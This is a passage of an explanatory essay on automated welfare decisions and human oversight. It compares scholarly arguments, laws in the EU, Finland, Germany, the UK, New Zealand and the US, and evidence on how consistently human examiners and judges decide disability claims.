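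Davis did not want to abolish discretion, since he accepted that rules cannot fit every unusual case. But the hospital excuse is the kind of excuse he thought agencies could turn into a rule. An official excuses one parent, the agency publishes the decision, other officials follow it, and in time it becomes a regulation. Adding the excuse to the code therefore gives Davis nearly everything he asked for, if the agency publishes it. Bovens and Zouridis found that code moves discretion to programmers, but Davis's remedies suit programmers too, because an agency can publish and review their choices as it can an official's.

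Equal treatment is a separate reason to prefer code. People in the same situation should receive the same decision, but officials given identical files often disagree, whereas a rule-based system is consistent. It is harder to decide what counts as the same situation. Mara and a man who overslept have identical records, each with a missed meeting and no listed excuse, so the software treats them alike although they differ in the one respect that matters. The fourth excuse fixes this, so equal treatment supports both the amendment and the code.

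It also implies that if Mara gets her 200 back, so should every parent the agency sanctioned last year for the same reason. An official who quietly lets her off does not help the other parents. Software could find them all in seconds, but only if the hospital appears in their files, and a form with three boxes would have given them nowhere to mention it.

Consistency can also reproduce existing unfairness. A rule that does not excuse claimants for taking a child to hospital falls hardest on lone parents, who often have nobody else to do it, even if the software applies the rule perfectly. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that, where there is background structural injustice, algorithmic systems left to themselves cannot meet a necessary condition of procedural justice. Applying a rule equally is therefore not enough to make decisions fair, whether software or officials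 apply it.

Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, tried to combine rules with discretion. He was deputy chairman of the commission that ran Britain's means-tested assistance when he wrote *Welfare "Rights", Law and Discretion* (1971). Campaigners at the time wanted enforceable legal rights to replace officials' discretion. They argued that people should not have to depend on an official's goodwill for the means to live, and that only a rule gives them something they can demand. Titmuss accepted that basic payments should be a matter of right, but he defended discretion for unusual and changing needs. He warned of a "pathology of legalism", in which rules built on precedent respond too slowly to changes in people's lives.

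The campaigners replied, with good reason, that discretion favours people who know how to ask. One compromise in Titmuss's spirit would allow discretion only in the claimant's favour, so that an official could cancel Mara's sanction but not impose one that the rules do not provide for. The fourth excuse would turn a favour to Mara into a right, as the campaigners wanted. But Titmuss's worry would apply again in the next unlisted emergency, when the victim would have to wait for new regulations.

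### Huq's case against a general right to a human decision

Governments have mostly favoured human judgement. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some form of human review for important AI decisions. Huq asks what could justify a general right to such review, and takes it to require a person to step in after the machine has classified someone.

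Besides replying to the arguments about reasons, dignity and individual treatment, Huq argues that adding human review can increase the total number of errors. Machines often make fewer mistakes than people in predictions with plenty of past data. Human reviewers overturn correct results as well as wrong ones, and because money and education also affect who appeals, the people who appeal are not reliably those who received wrong results. If the machine lacks some relevant fact, Huq argues, it is better to improve the machine, which helps everyone. Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

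Huq tests this against the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official found the mistake. Huq considers such stories misleading because they show the person whom human review helped but not the errors it introduced elsewhere.

The evidence comes mainly from criminal justice. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines, differences between judges' sentences rose sharply and in some places almost doubled. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made predictions of reoffending less accurate. These findings are good reasons to doubt that officials would improve a risk score, but they are less relevant to Mara's case, because her excuse is a past event that a letter from the hospital can confirm.

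Review may be worthwhile even where it increases the number of errors. Suppose software imposes 1,000 sanctions, of which 100 are mistaken, and all 1,000 claimants ask for a review. Officials lift 80 of the mistaken sanctions but also 90 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 20 wrongful sanctions and 90 people wrongly let off, a total of 110 errors instead of 100. If a wrongful sanction is $w$ times as bad as wrongly letting someone off, the review does more good than harm when $80w > 90$, or $w > 1.125$, leaving aside the officials' salaries. Taking 200 from Mara's award of 500 because she went to hospital is surely more than 1.125 times as bad as letting off someone who overslept.

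Huq would object that money paid to an undeserving person could have gone to a needy one. This is true of housing assistance if places are limited. It is less true of a benefit like Mara's, which the agency pays to everyone who meets the conditions, so the cost falls on public funds in general.

Huq also denies that a mistaken decision by itself shows that the state has wronged someone. Criminal courts knowingly accept some risk of convicting the innocent, and it matters more whether the system was flawed. But accepting that some errors will go undiscovered is different from leaving one in place after the claimant has produced the hospital letter. The agency would need a reason to keep the 200 from her, and the system's low error rate does not provide one.

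Adding the fourth excuse would satisfy Huq's position more easily than any other considered here, because it repairs the system for everyone. But someone first has to notice that the excuse is missing. Auditors could find the gap if they thought to look for it, but Mara already knows about it. Huq concedes that individual reviews might help to detect systemic problems, which is a reason to keep letting people appeal to an official even if many appeals turn out to be unfounded.

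Huq also limits the argument by excluding decisions with an ethical element, on the ground that machines could not make them in 2020 or for the foreseeable future. Whether Mara should have phoned from the ambulance is partly an ethical question. Language models can now discuss such questions at length, so this limit can no longer rest on ability alone. It also depends on whether a machine should have the authority to settle them, which again raises the issue of who answers for the decision.

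### Three models of a just decision

Much of this disagreement is about what a welfare decision is for. Mashaw found three answers in *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), his study of American disability benefits. He defined administrative justice as the qualities of a decision process that give people arguments for accepting its decisions. The table follows Halliday and Scott's summary of his models, in *A Cultural Analysis of Administrative Justice*, and adds Mara's case.

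| Model | What makes a decision just | Where the person stands | Mara's missed meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic rationality | It carries out the legislature's policy accurately, consistently and at reasonable cost | Above the cases, writing rules and checking results | Rule-makers decide whether hospital visits count, and software applies their answer |
| Professional treatment | Someone with professional judgement applies it to the client's needs | Beside the client, often over many meetings | The adviser asks whether the boy's asthma calls for different hours or other help |
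| Moral judgement | The claimant has a full and equal chance to establish a right | Across the table, hearing the claim | A hearing officer decides whether it was reasonable to miss the meeting without phoning |

The fourth excuse fully solves the problem under bureaucratic rationality, which regards junior officials' discretion as a threat to accuracy and consistency. It does little under professional treatment, where an adviser who learned about the asthma attack would want to know whether it was likely to happen again, and might never consider a sanction. Under moral judgement, the new excuse strengthens Mara's claim, but she still needs a hearing if the agency disputes that the attack was an emergency.

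Mashaw thought each model was attractive but tended to drive out the others. A hybrid is therefore harder to run than to design. If the adviser who is supposed to help Mara must also report her missed meetings to the sanctions software, Mara may become less willing to tell the adviser why she missed them.

His list is incomplete. Halliday and Scott note that he derived it from criticism of one programme at one time. They use a scheme by Robert Kagan that adds negotiation, which in Mara's case could simply mean that she and the adviser agree on another date. Michael Adler added three models based on management targets, consumer satisfaction and market competition. The market model lets unhappy customers go elsewhere, but claimants can't do that when only one agency pays their benefit.

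The models also do not match job titles neatly. *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* (Daly) suggests that the arrival of automated decisions may have shown that people sometimes expect professional treatment and moral judgement from officials who are neither trained professionals nor judges. Mara might reasonably expect both from whoever answers the phone when she calls about the missing 200. The agency would have to give that person time to listen and the power to cancel the sanction to meet that expectation.

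## What laws require of the human decision-maker

Where Mara lives largely determines whether she can reach an official with the power to cancel the sanction, and whether she can do so before she loses the 200. Some laws give her a right against decisions made by software alone. Others let an agency automate only decisions that need no individual judgement. Still others regulate the software or treat its output as the agency's own decision. In the United States, for reasons unrelated to computers, the Supreme Court gave welfare recipients a right to a hearing in 1970.

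### A right against decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Cutting Mara's payment clearly has legal effects.

Article 22 allows software to decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Consent is a poor basis for welfare decisions because someone who needs the money can hardly refuse, so agencies mostly rely on national law. But Article 22 expressly guarantees human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a chance to contest the decision only when the decision is based on a contract or consent. When a statute authorises the decision,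 that statute determines the safeguards. A bank's customer therefore has a firmer guarantee on paper than a benefit claimant. Decisions that use health data, as many disability benefit decisions do, also require explicit consent or a substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the software proposes. European regulators rejected this in guidance, quoted by Green, that requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and maintained that its customers made the decisions.

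The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, the woman would have had no remedy against SCHUFA, and the lender could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

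The ruling concerned private contracts, but its reasoning seems to apply to a welfare agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score. If officials agree with the score in 970 of 1,000 cases, that doesn't show whether they are deferring to it or agreeing because it is right. A court would need to know what they do when it is wrong. The ruling also doesn't settle how much a flag has to affect someone. Freezing Mara's payment would surely be significant enough, but only sending her file to an official might not be.

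### Automation only where nobody needs to judge

Finland and Germany have both made national rules, as Article 22 allows. Finland's took effect in May 2023, after a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis. Under the amended Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a decision if it has judged in advance that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. People must write the processing rules beforehand, which excludes a model that derives its rule from past cases. Unless the decision grants everything the person asked for, they must also be able to request a correction for free, and an official must decide that request.

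Section 31a of Book X of Germany's social code, which dates from 2017, allows an agency to issue a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The agency must also take account of relevant facts that the person reports and that the automatic procedure would not have found. Germany's general law on administrative procedure is stricter in one respect, because it expressly rules out full automation where the authority has discretion. Section 31a has no such exclusion, although discretion is an obvious reason to involve an official.

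The Finnish test therefore classifies kinds of decision in advance, while the German one can also remove a single case from a routine batch. If Mara's scheme allows only three excuses for a missed meeting, a Finnish agency could plausibly conclude that checking for them needs no judgement, and let software sanction her. If the law also accepts "any other good reason", an official would have to consider her reason before she could be sanctioned. In Germany, she could report that her son was in hospital, and the agency would have to take this into account if it was relevant under the law.

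Section 31a would have little effect if a form had only tick-boxes and no space for claimants to add information. German tax law addresses this problem by giving taxpayers a special field on the return, and an entry in that field counts as a reason for an official to handle the case.

Both countries also trust the agency to recognise when a decision needs judgement. That is a reasonable starting point, but the agency saves money whenever it decides that judgement isn't needed. A legislature that wants more automation can also rewrite a law so that decisions require no judgement.

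### Oversight of the system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems more than individual decisions. It classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. AI that only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task is exempt, unless it profiles people.

Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow software despite evidence that it is wrong. A separate article requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority,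 and to support them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require an official to approve every decision. An agency could comply by having trained staff supervise a system that decides thousands of cases, provided the staff can intervene. The GDPR and national law determine whether the agency may let the system decide alone.

The Act also leaves out much welfare automation. It defines AI by its capacity to infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would therefore cover a model that learned from old files which claimants to suspect, but not the calculation that gave Mara 850 instead of 1,000 when her employer paid early, however many people that calculation harmed. Coverage depends on the technology, though a mistake by either kind of program can leave a claimant unable to pay the rent.

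As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind any welfare agency. The Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments made that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit eligibility and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

### The computer's decision as the agency's own

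British law took a simpler approach long before the GDPR. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a minister's decision to be made by an official or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The official need not look at Mara's case. Her sanction is still legally the minister's decision, and she can challenge it like any other.

This has one advantage, which is that an agency cannot disown a result by blaming the machine. Judges can also reject the rule behind the result, but only if someone brings a case. They did so with Universal Credit's double-counted wages, Australia's automated debt scheme, Robodebt, and South Africa's online-only relief grant.

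Data protection law adds some safeguards, which Britain has recently changed. Article 22 still governed automated decisions in the UK in January 2026, when the law firm Shoosmiths wrote *Humans in the lead* for London's councils. The following month, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that drop the general prohibition on letting software make significant decisions alone. Organisations may now do so if they tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

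The rules apply only when three things are true, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* from the ICO, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in Britain. A system must be making a decision about a person, the decision must be significant, and there must be no meaningful human involvement. The regulator separates this involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from the "human intervention" that a person can request afterwards, in the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*

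If a competent official considers Mara's sanction before it takes effect, the agency doesn't owe her the four safeguards, at least under these provisions. This gives the agency an incentive to have an official only appear to consider it, so her protection depends heavily on how strictly the regulator defines "meaningful". According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the regulator's draft guidance would require the official to have real authority, understand the basis for the output and be able to override it. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

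New Zealand has gone further in the same direction. From July 2023, its social security law clearly authorised automated decisions only about certain child support payments, but the Ministry of Social Development was already using software for many other decisions, including some discretionary ones. The ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025) argued that returning to manual processing was unrealistic. For example, granting the Winter Energy Payment by hand to more than 900,000 people would take an estimated 600 full-time staff eight weeks.

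The New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, let the ministry approve an automated system "to make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the legislation it administers. Parliament passed the bill on 29 May 2026 under urgency, a procedure that skips the select committee stage and therefore public submissions, as Crimp reported in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*. It became an Act with royal assent on 4 June, according to the New Zealand Parliament. Most of it was due to take effect on 1 July. The provisions on children who turn 18 were to follow in September, and those on medical evidence on 30 November.

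The social development minister, Louise Upston, promised in the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) to automate only straightforward decisions that need no discretion. That resembles the Finnish rule, but neither the general power in the bill nor the ministry's own standard contains such a limit. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard* (2026), staff may automate a discretionary decision once they have identified the legal risks and someone has reduced, removed or accepted them. A future government could therefore abandon the promise without asking Parliament.

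The law also removed the need for discretion in some decisions. Previously, the ministry could keep paying for a dependent child who had turned 18 and was still at school. If the caregiver did not reply to its letter, software assumed that the child was still dependent and continued the payment until the end of the year. Now the ministry must remove the child from the benefit unless the caregiver confirms that the child is in education and not financially independent. A missed letter can therefore now lead to a wrongful denial rather than a wrongful payment. In its disclosure statement on the *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), the ministry expected this change to save about 20.5 million New Zealand dollars over five years. Some of the savings would presumably come from ending payments to ineligible families, but the statement does not estimate how much would come from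 eligible families who failed to reply.

The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) announced that, from 1 July, software would review benefits for people raising orphans and other children whose parents cannot care for them. The software continues the payment if the client confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if the client does not respond in time.

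Under the bill's safeguards, the ministry must generally give 20 working days' notice and can allow more time. A person must always be available as an alternative to the system, and staff may replace an automated decision only with one more favourable to the claimant. This arrangement is close to the compromise between Titmuss and the campaigners for welfare rights. If someone challenges a decision, a person must review it and can correct it and consider facts the software did not use. The bill also requires the ministry's standard to cover bias, transparency and human oversight, and to be drawn up in consultation with the Human Rights Commission as well as the Privacy Commissioner.

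In *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival*, the opposition MP Ricardo Menéndez March (2026) predicted that more people would lose support they were legally entitled to. He gave no figures, but automatic suspension is an obvious way this could happen. New Zealand's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025), had already pointed out that the country's Privacy Act does not expressly address the risks of automated decisions, and had asked for protections like those in the GDPR. It supported the bill's stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power.

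### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was eligible first discussed it with them. The city then gave the recipient seven days' notice and allowed a written reply. The recipient could have a full hearing only after the payments stopped.

The court held that ending welfare payments before a hearing violated the constitutional right to due process. It reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while waiting for the hearing, and may be too busy finding food and shelter to fight the case. Recipients must therefore get adequate notice and a chance to present their case orally to an impartial decision-maker before payments end. They may question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer, and the decision must rest on the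 law and the evidence at the hearing. The court thought written replies were inadequate for people who could not write well, and wanted recipients to be able to adapt their argument to what the decision-maker seemed to think important. It accepted that the government would pay some ineligible people in the meantime and might never get the money back.

The right to a hearing protects only people who already receive a benefit, and they have to ask for the hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court declined to extend the right to disability insurance, partly because that benefit does not depend on financial need and partly because the decision depends mainly on medical documents. Courts now weigh what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. Under this test, a high error rate in a mostly automated system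 would be a reason to require more procedure.

Federal rules for American food assistance allow software to compare records and calculate benefit amounts, but they require state employees hired under merit-based civil service standards to interview applicants and determine whether they are eligible. Merit hiring rules were meant to curb political patronage, and in practice this one has mainly limited the use of private contractors. It does not ensure that employees have enough time to think about each case.

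Mara's missed meeting shows how these laws treat an excuse. A missed letter is a harder case because she gives the agency nothing to consider. Suppose the agency writes to ask her to confirm that her circumstances are unchanged, and she doesn't see the letter because she is spending three weeks at the hospital with her son. Software then suspends her payment under a written rule. The table applies only the provisions discussed here, and other national rules may help her.

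| Law | Who must act before the payment stops | What Mara can get afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody, if national law authorises the suspension and provides safeguards | Whatever safeguards that law contains |
| Finland, Administrative Procedure Act | Nobody, if the agency has decided that such cases need no individual consideration | An official's decision on a free request for correction |
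| Germany, section 31a | An official, if something gives a reason to look at her case | The ordinary objection and appeal |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Nobody, since people wrote the rule | Nothing under this article |
| UK, 1998 and 2025 Acts | Nobody | Human intervention on request, and the ordinary appeal |
| New Zealand, 2026 Act | Nobody, once the notice period has passed | Review by a person who can restore the payment |
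| US, *Goldberg v. Kelly* | A hearing officer, but only if she requests a hearing in time | A later hearing, if the programme offers one |

Even *Goldberg*, which offers the most protection before the payment stops, does little for someone who isn't opening her post. If an official had to examine every suspension before it took effect, Mara would at least get a human review without having to ask for one. The official would also need to be able to telephone her, since the file would show only that she had not replied.

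### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green mainly argues that putting an official into the process may still achieve very little. Green examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and papers about two disputed American risk tools. These came from searches of the literature and recent legislation, so the counts show how policymakers approach the problem but not how common each approach is worldwide.

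Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, by which they generally mean that reviewers can disagree with the software, understand it, and consider all the relevant information.

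Green thinks all three approaches fail. A ban on solely automated decisions misses most of the disputed systems, because an official already makes the final decision in them, and an agency can escape the ban by adding a token reviewer. A right to human intervention afterwards leaves people whom the decision has already harmed to seek it themselves. Discretion does not help if officials override correct advice and accept wrong advice, as much of the research Green cites suggests they do. The documents that require meaningful input never define it precisely enough to tell whether an agency has provided it.

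Green's second point is that these policies can make matters worse by legitimising faulty systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, on condition that they used their own discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that must not change the sentence, and if it may change the sentence, the judge's discretion does not resolve doubts about the score's quality. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

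These examples show that agencies and courts use human oversight to defend disputed tools, but an agency under pressure to save money might have kept the tools without it. Green's evidence, like Huq's, comes mainly from predictions, especially in criminal justice, so it is a weaker objection to oversight by officials who check facts.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing the reviewers and letting the software run by itself. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it. It would first have to show in writing that the use should not be banned outright. Next, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that purpose. Where little discretion is needed and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, it could do most of the decision-making. Where much discretion is needed and the algorithm is untrustworthy,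 people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

An agency that wants people and software to work together would have to test the combination. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then testing the officials who would use the system, and continuing to monitor them after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system could start. One model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish their plans for surveillance technology and then get the council's approval.

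Under this approach, software would probably calculate Mara's benefit, once somebody had tested it on irregular paydays. An official would decide whether she had a good reason for missing a meeting. Using a score to predict which claimants will miss meetings would require evidence that advisers make better decisions with it than without it.

Much would depend on how seriously the approving body took its job. New Zealand's elected parliament approved the general power, but it dealt with the bill in a day. Green's scheme would at least have required published evidence about each system and time for the public to respond.

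### When review can work

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) shares much of Green's pessimism but is more hopeful. It discusses at length mistaken assumptions about reviewers, such as the belief that they always know what to do and are free to do it, but treats these as problems that organisations can reduce. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it sets out four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role.

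The official who signed Mara's refusal over the scrapped car may have met only the first requirement. The software presumably had a button for rejecting the proposal. But the file contained only the outdated register entry, managers questioned officials who disagreed with the software, and the official was trying to clear forty files that day. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that leaves about 11 minutes per file, assuming no breaks or telephone calls.

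Poland's employment service had a similar problem between 2014 and 2019, when it used software to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The service would still have complied with a law that required only that advisers have the power to override the software.

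The EDPS therefore directs most of its advice at organisations. They should give reviewers enough time, show them examples of the system's failures during training, and make sure nobody suffers for overriding it. Reviewers could record their own view before they see the software's, and in some cases two people could decide independently. Mixing fictional files into officials' work has an equivalent in airport security, where scanners sometimes insert fictional weapons into the images of real bags. This keeps screeners alert and lets their employer measure how many they miss.

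Outside auditors should also check how often officials agree with the system. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed it 95 per cent of the time. Like the earlier example of officials adopting the score in 970 of 1,000 cases, this is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the officers had stopped using their own judgment.

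Agencies that lack the resources to review every case may check a sample. The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds errors after the harm has occurred and can miss problems that affect small groups. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 suspensions are wrong because the software mishandles one unusual kind of household. A random sample of 200 suspensions would miss all 50 more than a third of the time. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence in its result is low, which would help if the system detects that these households are unusual.

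The paper expressly avoids interpreting the law, so meeting its four conditions does not prove that an agency complies with Article 22 or Article 14. The conditions are necessary, but meeting them does not guarantee good decisions. They still partly answer Green's complaint that nobody has defined meaningful oversight, because an auditor can check for most of them. Auditors cannot check for good intentions directly, but they can look at what managers reward. Green expects better training and design to improve review somewhat, but he regards the extent of the improvement as an open empirical question.

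Green objects that even ideal oversight would only make a system apply its rules and predictions more accurately. Better reviewers would therefore not help Mara while the law lists only three excuses.

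## How consistent officials are without algorithms

Where the law leaves room for judgement, the result can depend on which official handles the case. Software replaces or advises officials who differ from one another and are sometimes prejudiced, so any estimate of what automation would gain or lose has to start from how those officials actually decide.

### Two examiners with similar claims

Suppose two examiners at a disability benefits office each decide 100 claims in a year. Ruth approves 40 and Daniel approves 60. The gap is weak evidence that they judge claims differently if Daniel gets most of the cancer patients and Ruth gets most of the applicants with back problems. But if a computer sends each new claim to whichever examiner is next in line, their caseloads should be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded.

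The two examiners' rates could still differ by chance. If both had an underlying rate of 50 per cent, a gap of 20 points or more would appear less than 1 per cent of the time with 100 claims each, but about a quarter of the time with 20 each.

If luck doesn't explain the difference in their rates, Ruth and Daniel would have disagreed about at least 20 claims had they both decided the same 100. They could even have disagreed about all 100, if Daniel allowed exactly the 60 that Ruth denied. If each claim has a right answer, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so they would make at least 20 mistakes between them. The office can't tell from their rates who makes these mistakes. Ruth could be right about every claim if 40 are valid, and Daniel could be if 60 are. If 50 are valid, Ruth wrongly denies at least 10 and Daniel wrongly pays at least 10. To find out who is right, the office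 would need other evidence, such as the findings of a panel that examines the same applicants again.

### American disability examiners

*Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) made this kind of comparison on a very large scale. Social Security Disability Insurance pays American workers whose impairment prevents any substantial work and is expected to last at least a year or end in death. Examiners in state offices make the first decision. Managers of 12 offices told the researchers that a computer assigned nearly every claim to the next available examiner. The main exceptions were claims involving terminal illness and, in some offices, claims chosen to train new staff. The researchers could account for both because their data included each applicant's type of impairment.

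The study covers 2.2 million applications that about 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. For each applicant $i$, the researchers calculated how often the examiner allowed everybody else's claims:

$$z_i = \frac{A - d_i}{n - 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims the examiner decided, $A$ is the number allowed, and $d_i$ is 1 if the examiner allowed applicant $i$'s claim and 0 if not. Without this subtraction, a strong claim would raise its own examiner's rate and make the examiner look more lenient. The researchers then compared applicants at the same office whose examiners had different rates.

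An applicant whose examiner's approval rate was 10 percentage points higher was 2.3 points more likely to end up with the benefit, after any appeals. Extending this pattern from the strictest examiner to the most lenient implies that the final result depended on the examiner for 23 per cent of applicants. Another 57 per cent would have received the benefit whoever examined them, and 20 per cent would never have received it.

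The 23 per cent is easy to misread because it compares extremes. The same study contains several other estimates, which answer different questions.

| Question | Share of applicants |
|---|---|
| Could the first decision have been different with another examiner? | 60% |
| Could the final result, after appeals, have been different? | 23% |
| Could it have been different without the strictest and most lenient 1% of examiners? | Just under 11% |
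| Would it have changed if everyone had had their office's average examiner? | 2% |

The last figure is small because most examiners are close to their office's average. All of these estimates assume that a lenient examiner would allow any claim that a strict one allows. If examiners also disagree about which claims are strong, the true shares are probably larger, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the estimates, as they could for Ruth and Daniel. The decision depended on the examiner in 32 per cent of claims for mental disorders and 16 per cent of claims for muscle and bone conditions.

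Appeals account for the drop from 60 to 23 per cent. Three-quarters of refused applicants who appealed to a judge eventually got the benefit, but more than a third of those refused never appealed to a judge. Appeals also take time. Applicants with the most lenient examiners waited about 125 days less for a final answer than applicants with average ones, so a strict examiner means a longer wait even for people who eventually get the benefit.

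The study was mainly about how the benefit affects work. Because examiners were assigned almost at random, it was possible to compare similar people who did and did not receive the benefit. Among applicants whose result depended on the examiner, the employment rate two years later would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefit. The effect ranged from zero for people with the most severe impairments to 50 points for those with the least severe. Among people who applied in 2005, the average effect fell to 16 points after four years.

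Maestas and colleagues say only that at least one other examiner in the same office would have decided these cases differently, not that the lenient examiners were wrong. The study counted anyone who earned more than $1,000 in a year as employed, which is far below the programme's limit for substantial work. The share earning above that limit would have risen by 19 points or slightly less. Even these people may have been unable to work when they applied and recovered later, while others may have been able to work but found no job.

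### Judges who hear the appeals

Applicants who appeal then face judges who differ in how often they allow claims. An audit by the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General, *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), covered 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in the 2023 financial year. They allowed 57 per cent of claims on average, but individual judges' rates ranged from 6 to 95 per cent.

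Some of this gap could come from differences in the cases. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by Congress's auditors, used a statistical model to hold constant many characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices. A typical claim's chance of approval still differed by 46 percentage points between a strict judge (5th percentile) and a lenient one (95th percentile). The gap narrowed by 5 points between 2007 and 2015, which officials attributed to better quality checks and training. If they are right, an agency can make decisions somewhat more consistent without automating them.

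The inspector general's staff asked 27 employees why judges differ. The most common answer, from 12 of them, was that judges interpret the same evidence differently. Others mentioned access to health care, which affects how much medical evidence a claimant has, and the kinds of injury common in local industries. These factors could explain differences between regions, but hardly why one judge allowed 91 per cent of claims and a colleague in the same office 21 per cent, since the agency's policy is to assign cases in rotation.

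The SSA Office of the Inspector General concluded that an extreme rate does not in itself indicate wrong decisions. Part of its evidence was that the agency's Appeals Council agreed with most of the 24 most extreme judges in more than 70 per cent of the decisions it reviewed. But the council asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused discretion. In a borderline case, either allowing or refusing the claim could pass that test. The council's agreement shows that many of these decisions were defensible, but a claimant's income may still have depended on which judge was assigned the case.

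### Unequal treatment in welfare offices

Comparing examiners' average rates does not show whether they treat some groups worse than others. To find that out, researchers can send officials nearly identical requests and vary who appears to be asking.

In *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination*, Hemker and Rink (2017) emailed all German welfare offices as fictional people, randomly varying five of the senders' traits. According to The Local, a news site, the 408 emails asked which documents were needed to apply for unemployment benefit, and the senders had German, Turkish or Romanian-sounding names. Offices replied about equally often to everyone, but people who seemed not to be German received significantly worse answers. Someone who gets an incomplete list of documents may give up before applying. The difference appeared larger in offices run by local governments than in those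 belonging to the national bureaucracy. Which areas had which type of office was not random, so something else about those areas could explain this.

Local attitudes may be part of the explanation. Rueß, Schneider and Vogler (2025), in *Illiberal Norms, Media Reporting, and Bureaucratic Discrimination*, asked 1,400 German welfare caseworkers to choose between pairs of unemployment benefit applicants. Discrimination against Romanians was greater in regions with stronger anti-immigrant sentiment, according to Zeppelin University's *New Publication in Comparative Political Studies* (2025). The effect of regional attitudes was especially strong after caseworkers had seen negative news about immigrants. These were survey choices, and the same caseworkers may decide real claims differently.

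In a Czech field experiment, Montag found discrimination by socioeconomic status as well as ethnicity. Roma tend to have lower status, so they faced both kinds.

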